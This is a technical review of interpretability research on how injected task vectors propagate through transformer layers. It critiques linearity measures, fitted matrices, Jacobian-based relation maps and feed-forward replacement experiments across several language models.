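Yang and colleagues tested whether these additions explain the effect of a task vector. They multiplied θ by the OV matrix of every head above the injection layer, summed the products, rescaled the sum to the length of θ and injected it in place of θ. Also adding the original θ at the final layer, to restore what the skip connections would have carried there, made practically no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstructed vector recovered much of the accuracy gain. The reconstruction also worked in Llama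 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

The successes show that the heads' OV matrices can convert θ into another vector that performs the task. They are weaker evidence about how θ itself travels, because the sum is injected at the original layer and passes through all the upper layers again. If M is the sum of the OV matrices, the experiment measures the effect of WMθ at the top. But if the heads rotate θ, then Mθ, with suitable attention weights, should make up most of the difference between Wθ and θ. Adding Mθ at the final layer would test this more directly. Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's share at its own layer, which is closer to what happens in the model, but accuracy was lower than when they injected the whole sum at once. They attribute this to hidden states having very different sizes at different layers,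 which makes it hard to scale each share properly.

As a control, they built a similar vector from the feed-forward parts by giving each one θ as input and summing the outputs. This vector recovered far less of the gain, and adding it to the OV vector brought no improvement, so they concluded that attention is the main route.

However, the control puts the feed-forward parts at a disadvantage. In the real model, they receive θ added to a hidden state h, so the effect of θ is the change in output when the input goes from h to h + θ. For a nonlinear function, this change can differ greatly from the output for θ alone. For example, a gate multiplies two numbers that both depend on the hidden state. If both equal x, the output is x², and raising x from 5 to 6 changes it by 11, while an input of 1 alone gives an output of 1. OV matrices are linear, so they don't have this problem.

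An experiment that kept the hidden state in place found a much larger role for the feed-forward part. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. They took the vector for the second-to-last layer, which has only one more block to pass through, and added it after that block's attention part, so that only the feed-forward part and the unembedding could respond to it. The vector kept more than half of its accuracy gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70 percent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Adding it after the whole block reduced the gain to about what a vector trained for the last layer achieved, so the feed-forward part contributed to the gain. In the Qwen model, giving the vector to the value path of a single attention head supplied the rest of the gain, an OV effect that is small next to the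 feed-forward part's. These results show that the feed-forward control can't settle whether the OV account is correct, but they don't refute that account, because the vectors serve a different purpose from a classification task vector and were tested in one block only.

Ablation provides the most consistent evidence on the role of attention heads. Yang and colleagues scored each head above the injection layer by multiplying the size of its output by how sensitive the correct label's probability was to that output. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 10 percent, or about 50 of some 500 heads in Llama 3.1 8B with injection at layer 16. In every model, this reduced accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of random heads. The top-scoring heads were most common right after the injection layer. In Llama 3.1 8B and four other Llama models, they became more common again near the top layers.

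Because the score measures influence on the correct answer, it could also select heads that carry information about the review, which the model needs with or without a task vector. The attention patterns are partial evidence against this, because a head can pick up a vector injected at the last token only if it attends to that token. Random heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, which often holds little useful information, while key heads put much more weight on the last few tokens.

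The effect may be more concentrated for some types of vector than for others. *Steering Awareness* (2025) examined how models detect that someone has injected a concept into their hidden states. Removing the five most important heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3 percent. Yang and colleagues removed ten times as many heads, across many layers, so the two results are compatible if many heads contribute.

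### A stretch can turn a vector too

The claim that late layers mainly rescale a vector is based on the cosine between θ and Qθ, which does not measure any change in direction caused by S. For example, the matrix diag(1, 3) is a pure stretch, so its Q is the identity and the cosine is exactly 1 for every vector. But the matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), which turns the vector by about 27 degrees.

With more unequal factors, the turn can be much larger. If the largest factor of a stretch is κ times the smallest, the stretch can turn some vector by an angle whose cosine is

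2√κ / (1 + κ).

For κ = 3 this gives 30 degrees, and for κ = 100 about 79 degrees. A symmetric stretch with only positive factors always turns a vector by less than 90 degrees. Unrelated directions in the residual stream are nearly perpendicular, so a stretch can still supply nearly all the turning that a task vector needs. Suppose θ has a cosine of 0.1 with a label direction, which puts it about 84 degrees away. A stretch that multiplies the component along the label direction by 100 and leaves everything else unchanged brings θ to within 6 degrees of that direction, with Q still equal to the identity.

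Looking only at Q can also lead to the opposite mistake of reporting a strong rotation for a vector that the full matrix leaves unchanged. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) maps the vector (1, 0) to itself. Its stretch turns this vector 45 degrees counterclockwise, and its rotation Q turns it 45 degrees back.

A high cosine between θ and Qθ in late layers therefore does not establish that they merely rescale θ, nor does a low cosine in early layers establish that they turn it. The cosine between θ and Wθ would measure the total turn, and the ratio of their lengths would give the scaling. If S scaled all the relevant axes by similar factors, the rotation angle and the total turn would agree, but Yang and colleagues do not report these factors.

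### How well the data determine Q

Another difficulty is that Q's effect on a vector can depend on how W treats other directions, and the sample prompts left most of those directions unconstrained in the fitted matrices. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) and the identity matrix both leave (1, 0) unchanged, but they have different Qs.

Much depends there on the fit's starting matrix, which Yang and colleagues do not specify. Q would tend to look like the identity there if the fit started at the identity, but would contain an arbitrary rotation if it started from small random numbers. The polar decomposition makes these remnants of the starting matrix more prominent because Q preserves lengths, so a direction that W multiplies by 0.001 counts as much in Q as one that W multiplies by 10.

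More data might not determine Q everywhere. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94 percent of the dimensions at a layer have no visible effect on the output. If the true map sends these directions to zero, Q is not unique no matter how many prompts researchers collect. If it sends them close to zero, small errors can change Q completely.

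Qθ may be more reliable than Q as a whole. If θ lies along one of the axes of S, then Wθ is a multiple of Qθ, and the poorly covered directions do not affect the result. This holds exactly in the noise-free limit. The angle between θ and Sθ would measure how close the actual fits come to it.

The trend with depth is also hard to explain as an artifact of the starting matrix. Yang and colleagues used the same fitting procedure at every layer, and the cosine still rose toward the last layers in all eight models, so the layers themselves must differ in some way. The simplest explanation is that late layers have fewer blocks after them to add anything to θ. Skip connections alone would then make the final change more similar to the injected vector at late layers, even if those layers had no special tendency to stretch it.

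### Following the perturbation without a fitted matrix

Researchers can avoid the problem of an underdetermined Q by recording how a perturbation changes from one layer to the next. Sinii and colleagues did this for their reasoning vectors, training a separate vector for each layer. After an early vector passed through several blocks, the resulting perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for the later layer. Perpendicular vectors can sometimes have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither performed as well as the original.

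At the top of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the perturbations had largely converged. For any two injection layers except the last, the average final changes had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. These changes fell into two groups, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. The boundary is about 64 percent of the way up the 28-layer model, close in relative depth to the switch between layers 18 and 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

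The convergence supports Yang and colleagues' idea of a common destination, but the last-layer vector doesn't fit it. If late vectors were what early vectors become after rotation, this vector should have resembled the early vectors' final effect, yet its effect had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt recovered about three quarters of its gain. SST-2 vectors may converge more fully, because a classification task with two answer words gives vectors fewer different ways to improve the answers than mathematical reasoning does.

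*Steering Awareness* also provides direct evidence that perturbations turn steadily toward a common direction as they move up through the layers. For 18 concepts not used to find a shared "detection direction", the cosine between the perturbation and this direction rose at every step from layer 28 to layer 41, with little difference between concepts. However, this direction represents a signal of detection rather than a task's answer words.

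Directions that researchers extract anew at each layer also change quickly. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the cosine between a steering direction and its counterpart was about 0.5 two layers away and near chance eight layers away. The relations between different directions at the same layer were much more stable, as expected if the directions rotate together, since an unequal stretch would generally change the angles between them. The direction for a risk-taking persona kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers, so not all directions turn at the same rate. Comparing extracted directions can't show what happens to a vector injected at one layer and carried through later layers.

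Nadaf's results seem to contradict gradual rotation toward the answer. If layers turn an early vector toward answer words, those words should become readable in later layers. For the capitals task in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, injecting a vector at layer 4 gave 88 percent accuracy, but the logit lens ranked the correct token in its top ten for at most 7.8 percent of prompts at any layer after injection. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, by contrast, injecting a vector for naming an object's color raised the share of prompts with the correct token in the top ten from 1.2 to 91.8 percent.

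The low figure for Llama is probably partly due to the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens reads the model's next-token prediction, so it should find the answer whenever the model is about to give it. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but checked the logit lens only for the answer's first token. If the model writes another word before "Paris", steering still counts as successful but the logit lens check fails.

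Nadaf also trained a tuned lens to try to rule out a change of coordinates between layers as the explanation for the gaps between steering and decoding, and 13 of the 14 gaps remained. But this version of the lens could only rescale each coordinate separately and add a constant, so it could correct a stretch along the coordinate axes but not undo a general rotation, which requires mixing coordinates.

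## How much of the linearity comes from the skip connection?

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on ordinary text, a linear map can predict nearly all of a hidden state from the one a layer below. Yang and colleagues see this earlier result as support for their fitted matrix. But the skip connection alone would produce most of this state-to-state linearity, even if no linear map could predict what the model's blocks computed.

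### A score of 0.99 from one layer to the next

Razzhigaev and colleagues collected hidden states from models of the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. Let xᵢ be the hidden state of token i at one layer and yᵢ its hidden state at the next, each measured from the average over all tokens. Their linearity score is

1 − min_A Σ‖Axᵢ − yᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ‖²

where A can be any matrix and the sums run over all tokens. The score is 1 if some matrix predicts the later states exactly, and 0 if no matrix does better than always guessing the average. It generalizes an older measure, Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections in place of A. Because A is unrestricted, a high score doesn't show whether a layer rotates hidden states, stretches them or leaves them alone.

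The scores were close to 1 in every model, with a headline figure of 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues partly explained this by showing that the blocks' outputs were small compared with the residual stream, and that the score fell markedly when they predicted only the update yᵢ − xᵢ, which leaves out the skip connection's contribution.

The reason for the fall is simple algebra. If A predicts yᵢ with a certain error, then A − I, where I is the identity matrix, predicts the update yᵢ − xᵢ with exactly the same error. Subtracting the skip connection's contribution therefore doesn't change the smallest achievable error. It only changes the total variation by which the formula divides that error. If S is the score for whole hidden states, S_f the score for updates, and r the variation of the updates divided by the variation of the later hidden states, then

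1 − S = r(1 − S_f).

When r is small, S is close to 1 whatever S_f is. Suppose a block adds an output with 10 percent of the stream's norm that is uncorrelated with the stream and that no linear map can predict, so that S_f = 0. Squared lengths of uncorrelated vectors add up on average, so r = 0.01/1.01 and the score is

S = 1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

With the same r, a block whose output was 90 percent linearly predictable would score about 0.999, less than 0.01 higher than a completely unpredictable block.

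The 10 percent in this example refers to variation around the average hidden state. Hidden states can share a large constant component, which adds to their length but not to their variation. An output that is tiny relative to the full hidden state may therefore be much larger relative to the part that differs between tokens.

The same algebra affects *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026), a follow-up on models that process both images and text. It reported nearly perfect linearity in two such models, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, with and without the skip connection. But its published formula for the score without the skip connection subtracts the earlier hidden state and does not divide by the variation of the update. As printed, the formula equals the ordinary score, so it could not show a drop. The text scores also come from fewer tokens (1,563) than dimensions (4,096), so,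 as with Yang and colleagues' matrix, even a perfect fit would not be evidence of linearity. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test, though even there the best matrix would explain about 19 percent of the variation in pure noise.

### What changes during training

If the skip connection supplies most of the score, the score should be high even before training. Razzhigaev and colleagues examined saved versions of several models from different stages of pretraining. They found that the average score, with the skip connection included, gradually fell, so the models became less linear from layer to layer as pretraining progressed. According to the formula, the score could fall because the updates grew larger or because they became less predictable, and the score for whole hidden states doesn't distinguish between these causes.

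Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on three question-answering and inference datasets and on a task of rating responses. The linearity score without the skip connection rose in all 28 cases, with increases ranging from 0.004 for GPT-2 on one dataset to 0.382 for OPT-1.3B on another. This rise is not the direct opposite of the decline during pretraining, which was in the score with the skip connection. Updates can become more predictable while also growing larger, in which case the two scores may move in different directions.

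The distinction also helps explain a result that Razzhigaev and colleagues found contradictory. They trained small models with an extra term that favored similar directions in successive hidden states. The blocks became less linear when measured without the skip connection, although one would expect the extra term to make the layers more linear. In the larger model, with 650 million parameters, the average score on the SuperGLUE language benchmark rose from 43.3 to 46.1. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggested that the model compensates for the similarity of its hidden states with stronger nonlinear processing. The algebra at least shows that the result is not contradictory, since keeping updates small lowers r but does not prevent S_f from falling.

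### From one layer to thirty-two

A task vector injected early has to pass through most of the model, so high scores between neighboring layers matter only if they carry over to long stretches. In general they don't. Suppose that each of 32 blocks adds an output with 10 percent of the stream's current norm, and that no linear map can predict any of it from what came before. The stream's squared length then grows by a factor of 1.01 per layer. The share of the final variation that a linear map from the first layer can explain is

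1/1.01³² ≈ 0.73.

Every single step scores 0.99, yet 27 percent of the final variation is out of the linear map's reach.

The calculation assumes that each addition is uncorrelated with everything already in the stream, but this is not true of real blocks. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each block's output with the current hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school math problems. After the lowest layers, outputs in the first half of the model mostly pointed against the hidden state, erasing part of it. Around the middle, they abruptly switched to pointing along it, strengthening what was there. At about the same depth, outputs became much smaller relative to the stream, and they grew again only in the last few layers.

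Correlations of this kind don't necessarily change the result much. If each block in the example also erased 5 percent of the existing hidden state, the explainable share would fall from 73 to 70 percent. If each block instead strengthened the hidden state by 5 percent, the share would rise to 75 percent.

Correlations among the updates themselves can matter far more. Suppose that only the first of the 32 blocks adds an unpredictable part, with 10 percent of the stream's norm, in previously unused directions. Each of the other 31 blocks then enlarges the content of those directions by 10 percent, an exactly linear operation. The first step scores 0.99 and all the others score 1. By the end, the unpredictable part is almost twice as long as the original state, and a linear map from the first block's input to the final state explains only 21 percent of the variation. If later blocks erased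 the unpredictable part instead, the map would explain nearly all of the variation. Real models can therefore fall above or below the figure of 73 percent.

There is evidence that real updates are correlated. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) combines the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the "effective depth". It is 1 if all L layers hold the same representation, up to rotation and overall scaling, and L if the layers have nothing in common. The paper proves that for a stream built from equally strong, uncorrelated updates, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. A model with such a stream would appear to have fewer than two distinct layers even if every block contributed something entirely new.

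Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models, and fifteen scored 20 to 44 percent below even this reference value. The gap remained when they adjusted the reference for the measured sizes of the updates, but adjusting for the measured similarity between updates more than closed the gap. They therefore attribute most of the gap to correlated updates, and warn against reading a low effective depth as a sign of wasted layers.

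### Does a fitted map do better than copying?

One way to account for the skip connection is to compare a fitted matrix with simply copying the earlier state. Kayal and Dashti (2026) made this comparison in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, using seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. For each subject, they fitted a single matrix to all the layer-to-layer steps, which is a stricter test than fitting a new matrix at every layer.

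The fitted matrix explained about 99 percent of each step in the interior of every model. But in Qwen2.5-3B, copying the previous state gave a relative error of 0.245, averaged over depth on five of the subjects, and the matrix reduced this only to 0.190. The matrix therefore captured something beyond the skip connection, but most of its accuracy came from hidden states changing little from one layer to the next. Kayal and Dashti also measured errors against the full length of the hidden state instead of its variation, so any constant component that persists between layers counts as a successful prediction.

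The paper also tests a nonlinear method and takes its higher error as support for linearity. But the method's lowest error was 0.64, much worse than copying. It probably fitted the data badly, and the comparison is weak evidence about how nonlinear the layers are.

For longer jumps, a fitted map has a clearer advantage over copying. In 2023, Yom Din and colleagues tested how well their linear shortcuts reproduced later hidden states of GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia sentences. The fitted maps came closer than copying throughout both models. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers, so the linear maps can't have succeeded there just because the hidden states stayed almost the same.

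Another approach is to remove the skip connection and score each block's update, as Razzhigaev and colleagues did. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that the score in Mistral 7B rose from 0.17 for the first block to 0.58 for block 15 and 0.93 for the last. In GPT-2, all blocks scored about 0.95. The intermediate Mistral values are hard to interpret because Salfati fitted and scored the maps on the same 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of dimensions. Without a penalty on large entries, such a fit would explain about half of pure noise. The last block's value is better supported, because replacing that entire block with a linear map raised perplexity on new text by only 1.71, in a model whose perplexity was 11.32 in a related test.

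The low scores at the bottom of a model may reflect context brought in by attention rather than strong nonlinearity in the first blocks. Before the first block, a token's hidden state in Mistral or Qwen is the same in every context, so it can't predict what attention brings in from the preceding tokens. Even a head with constant attention weights, which would be exactly linear in all the hidden states together, would lower the score. Kayal and Dashti found that their matrix explained nothing of the first step in Qwen2.5-3B, and called this step strongly nonlinear. Imported context and their use of one matrix for all depths could together account for much of that failure. An injected vector could still pass unchanged through a layer that scores low for these reasons.

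### What the score counts

Both versions of the score weight every direction by its variation, and variation is distributed very unevenly. Salfati found that 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variation after block 3 of GPT-2. A map could reproduce those two, miss everything else and still score 0.9.

The directions with little variation matter a great deal to the model. When Salfati projected hidden states in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto the 64 directions with the most variation, which preserved about 99 percent of the total variation, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. With 256 directions, which preserved about 99.9 percent, it was still 145. A linear map that explains 99 percent of a layer's variation could therefore lose most of what the model needs to predict the next word. It could also lose an injected task vector that points in a direction the map doesn't capture.

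### The feed-forward part alone

Feed-forward parts allow a cleaner test because the comparison excludes the skip connection. A linear map can receive the same input as the part it approximates, so any error in a well-fitted map reflects nonlinearity in that part.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted linear maps with a constant term to the feed-forward parts of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, three small models with 12 blocks and 768-dimensional hidden states. Whipp recorded inputs and outputs for about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, computed the least-squares map exactly, and scored it on held-out tokens.

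| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The scores follow no common pattern over depth. GPT-2 is least linear in its upper-middle blocks, at depths where Pythia-160m is fairly linear, and neighboring blocks can differ by half the scale. The profiles were similar on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95, but individual values are less certain. For example, block 10 of GPT-2 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens and 0.43 in a cross-validation.

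Whipp concludes that training determines how linear a feed-forward part is, because GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function but very different profiles. But the two models also differ in design, since GPT-2's feed-forward part receives the attention part's result, while Pythia's feed-forward and attention parts work in parallel on the same input. The differences between blocks within each model are better evidence for Whipp's conclusion, because all 12 blocks have the same design.

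*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations of a feed-forward network, assuming its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network became less linear as it learned to recognize handwritten digits. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear approximation became much worse, while the quadratic one hardly changed and still explained over 95 percent of the output's variation at the end.

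Whipp looked for similar quadratic structure in language models and found almost none. The test kept the best linear map fixed and added a bilinear term, which multiplies pairs of quantities computed from the input. This term improved the score by less than 0.01 in half of the 36 feed-forward parts, and the largest gain was 0.13. The gains were unrelated to how much the linear map left unexplained (correlation 0.004).

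Whipp's test shows that a few products can't fix the linear fit, but it does not rule out that the remainder is quadratic. Whipp's term used only 16 products, whereas a full quadratic function of 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct squares and products. In llama-160m, each feed-forward part multiplies 3,072 pairs of numbers in its gate. Belrose and Rigg used full quadratic functions on a much simpler network, so the two results are compatible.

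### How a linear fit can mislead

Whipp solved for each map exactly because fitting it by gradient descent can give badly wrong scores. For block 1 of GPT-2, a linear map trained for 3,000 steps scored about 0.25, while the exact solution scored 0.95. Gradient descent would have needed around 50,000 steps to reach that score. The inputs vary about 30 million times as much in some directions as in others, and gradient descent learns the directions with little variation extremely slowly. An insufficiently trained map would make a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear. The same problem can arise with any matrix that researchers fit by gradient descent to hidden states or to the effects of task vectors.

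A high exact score can also be misleading. Block 2 of GPT-2 has the highest score in the survey, 0.996, but that score comes mainly from one output direction. Its effective rank, which Whipp measured as the number of directions a map needs to reach 90 percent of the full map's score, was 1. When Whipp scored each of the 768 output coordinates separately, the median was only 0.16. The first block of Pythia-160m had a lower overall score of 0.92, but an effective rank of 376 and a median of 0.89. The Pythia block is the more linear of the two for studying how task vectors travel, because its linear map describes most output directions well.

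The score is also a poor measure of how much the model depends on the part that the linear map misses. Whipp replaced each feed-forward part with its linear map and measured the change in perplexity. In llama-160m, whose normal perplexity is about 41, the replacement in block 0 raised perplexity by 76 even though the map scored 0.96. Adding the 16 products improved the score by just 0.002 but reduced the increase to 43. In GPT-2, where block 0 scored only 0.79, the replacement raised perplexity by 2.6.

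Replacing a highly nonlinear part with a poor fit does limited damage if the rest of the residual stream already carries most of what later layers need. Whipp tested two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, where linear maps scored only 0.04 to 0.07. Replacing either block's feed-forward part with a simple substitute still raised perplexity by only 3 to 5 points from a baseline of 19.8.

### Replacing feed-forward parts with matrices

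Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced individual feed-forward parts with their best linear maps in six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 parts raised perplexity by at most 3.7 percent. The Pythia models were more sensitive. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was below 4 percent for each of layers 7 to 15, but 513 percent for the first layer.

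Even if replacing a feed-forward part with a linear map does little harm, the part may not be nearly linear, because deleting it might also have done little harm. Balogh's experiments do not include this comparison. Salfati makes a similar comparison for the last block of Mistral 7B. Deleting only the feed-forward part raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing the whole block with a linear map raised it by 1.71, so the map did reproduce something useful in that block.

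Averages over many tokens also hide occasional large errors. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that the linear map increased the loss by only 0.003 for the median token but by at least 0.45 for the worst 5 percent. An increase of 0.45 cuts the probability of the correct next word by more than a third. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linear maps between some layers of OPT-1.3B also had small errors for most tokens and very large ones for a few. Balogh could not predict the difficult cases from the tokens alone, since the same word might need the nonlinear computation in one context and not in another. Good average results on ordinary text therefore don't show whether a linear map works at the one token where a model has to answer a task prompt.

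Making several layers linear at once raises perplexity more than the single-layer results suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any single feed-forward part in layers 4 to 15 with a linear one raised perplexity by no more than about 2.5 percent. If these increases compounded, replacing all twelve would raise it by at most 34 percent. The actual increase was 246 percent, and 300 steps of fine-tuning only reduced it to 72 percent.

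Salfati observed the same problem with entire blocks. As five blocks were replaced by linear maps one after another, the scores of successive fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60, and perplexity rose by 151. According to Salfati, this happens because the skip connections carry each map's errors forward to later layers, and those layers then receive hidden states unlike the ones on which they had looked linear. These failures show that the whole stretch of layers has to be tested, even when individual layers have high linearity scores. A single matrix fitted directly from an injected vector to its effect at the top could still work, because it doesn't chain approximations together.

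Balogh got much better results by replacing the nonlinear parts one at a time, starting from the middle of the model, and briefly fine-tuning the remaining layers after each step. Perplexity was 9.3 percent lower after the first two replacements and back at its starting value after five. Balogh took this as evidence that some of the nonlinear parts had been harmful.

The improvement more likely came from the fine-tuning itself. In a longer experiment with four linear layers, perplexity fell by 13.5 percent, but it fell by 14.8 percent when Balogh fine-tuned the original model by the same amount and replaced nothing. Only a version that could blend each linear map with the original nonlinear part did better, lowering perplexity by 17.3 percent. Because fine-tuning also changes the network, these results show that a model can be trained to work with fewer nonlinear parts, but they don't show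 that the original model depended little on them.

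## Linear maps that hold for one prompt

Most of the maps in the previous section had to fit thousands of tokens at once. A linear map for a single prompt is easier to obtain, because researchers can compute it from the model's own operations instead of fitting it to data. They have done this in three main ways, which hold different things fixed and so can show different things about an injected vector.

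### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, turned entire models into exact linear maps, one prompt at a time. The method works because normalization, attention and gates have something in common. Each multiplies a quantity that is linear in the hidden states by a factor that also depends on them. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records these factors and then treats them as constants:

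- In normalization, the constant is the size by which the model divides the hidden state.
- In attention, the constants are the softmax weights.
- In a gate, the constants are the set of numbers that has gone through the activation function, while the other set can still vary.

Every block is then linear, and so is the whole stack. If x₀, …, x_k are the vectors with which the prompt's tokens enter the first layer, the model's final hidden state for the last token is

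y = M₀x₀ + M₁x₁ + … + M_k x_k,

with one matrix M for each token. The formula needs no constant term because the models that Golden studied, unlike GPT-2, add no constants of their own.

Golden computes the matrices by treating the factors as constants when taking derivatives, which programmers call detaching them. Detaching the factors doesn't change the model's output. For an eight-token prompt, the computation took about ten seconds in Llama 3.2 3B.

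On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the final hidden state of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million. The error was about one in a thousand at half precision, and the published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ at double precision. If rounding were the only source of error, we would expect the error to shrink as the arithmetic becomes more precise.

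### What the exactness does not cover

For any function F and nonzero input x, the matrix F(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to F(x), so an exact matrix for one input is not evidence that F is linear. Golden's matrices are more informative because they consist of the model's own weights and factors, but they still depend on a choice. Suppose a gate multiplies u = 2 by v = 5. Fixing u gives the linear function 2v, and fixing v gives 5u. Both equal 10 on this prompt, but the first depends on v and the second on u. Golden could have fixed the other side of each gate and obtained different matrices that were equally exact.

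The matrices also change with the prompt. Golden showed that the matrix for the first token changes each time the model adds a word to the text, and therefore calls the map "pointwise linear" in the published version. In contrast, a network whose only activation function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, can be piecewise linear, with one matrix for a whole region of inputs.

Even on the same prompt, the frozen map can't predict what happens when someone adds a vector. To see why, write the model as F(x) = A(x)x, where A(x) contains all the factors. Adding a vector d changes the output by

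F(x + d) − F(x) = A(x)d + [A(x + d) − A(x)](x + d).

The frozen map gives only the first term. The second term is the effect d has by changing the normalization, the attention weights and the gates, and it need not be small. For example, freezing the first factor of F(x) = x·x at 3 gives the map 3x, which correctly gives 9 at x = 3. But the map's slope is 3, while the true slope there is 6, so the map misses half of the response to even a tiny change.

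The ordinary Jacobian, by contrast, gives the right slope, 6, but multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. Golden found that in real models, too, the ordinary Jacobian times the input was far from the actual output. Normalization alone would cause a large error of this kind. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so multiplying the vector by the Jacobian of normalization gives zero.

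Golden argues that a language model's behavior near an input matters less because text can only supply the vocabulary's fixed vectors. This argument does not apply to task vectors, which push hidden states to places that ordinary tokens may not reach. For task vectors, the two terms of the formula would be worth measuring separately. The first covers transport along fixed paths, including the OV circuits that Yang and colleagues say account for much of the effect. The second covers changes in what the model attends to or lets through its gates.

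Golden also tried the frozen maps on new prompts to steer the model. When the map from "The Golden Gate" was mixed into an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B, the model continued "Here is a painting of the" with "the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Given "I'm going to arizona to see the", Llama 3.1 8B wrote about the Grand Canyon and then named a hiking trail after the bridge. These are pilot examples, but they suggest that a frozen map carries the answer from its old prompt into new text, whereas a general rule for processing text would have produced an answer suited to the new prompt.

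### One affine map for a relation

Researchers can average Jacobians to get a map that works for more than one prompt. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) does this for relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token at an intermediate layer, and F(s) the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Because s and F(s) are at different tokens, the path between them has to go through attention.

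Near one example s₁ with Jacobian J₁, the first-order approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁).

This is an affine map with matrix J₁ and constant F(s₁) − J₁s₁. Hernandez and colleagues computed both for eight examples of the relation, placing the other seven in the prompt each time, and averaged them to get a matrix W and a constant b. Their map for new subjects is

R(s) = βWs + b,

where β is a correction factor.

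Using Jacobians avoids the shortage of data that affects Yang and colleagues' fitted matrix. A recorded change shows what the model does to one vector, whereas a Jacobian covers small changes in every direction, so eight examples are enough to determine W completely. Ordinary linear regression on the same eight examples gave less accurate maps.

Hernandez and colleagues introduced β because the maps underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. They trace this to normalization, which the model applies to s before using it and again to the final hidden state. Because normalization discards length, a linear approximation can predict the direction of a change correctly but not its size. In GPT-J, the actual change between two subjects was on average 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times for countries and their capitals. Hernandez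 and colleagues used β = 2.25 for all relations in this model.

Other nonlinear steps could produce the same underestimate. If the output is nearly constant around each subject and changes quickly in between, like an S-shaped curve, then slopes measured at the subjects will be too small. Averaging can shrink the matrix further. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve lengths, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* for Jacobians averaged over a large collection of texts, and conclude that the average favors directions whose effect is similar in every context. Eight prompts about one relation should differ much less than a whole collection of texts, but any differences among their Jacobians still weaken W. A β well above 1 is therefore a sign that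 the relation is not strictly linear, whatever the cause.

### How often the relation maps worked

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only subjects for which the model answered correctly. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the full model predicted the same first token. In 48 percent of the relations, the map agreed with the model for a majority of subjects. Average faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.59, compared with 0.43 without the correction factor and 0.17 for the constant b alone, which gives every subject the same answer.

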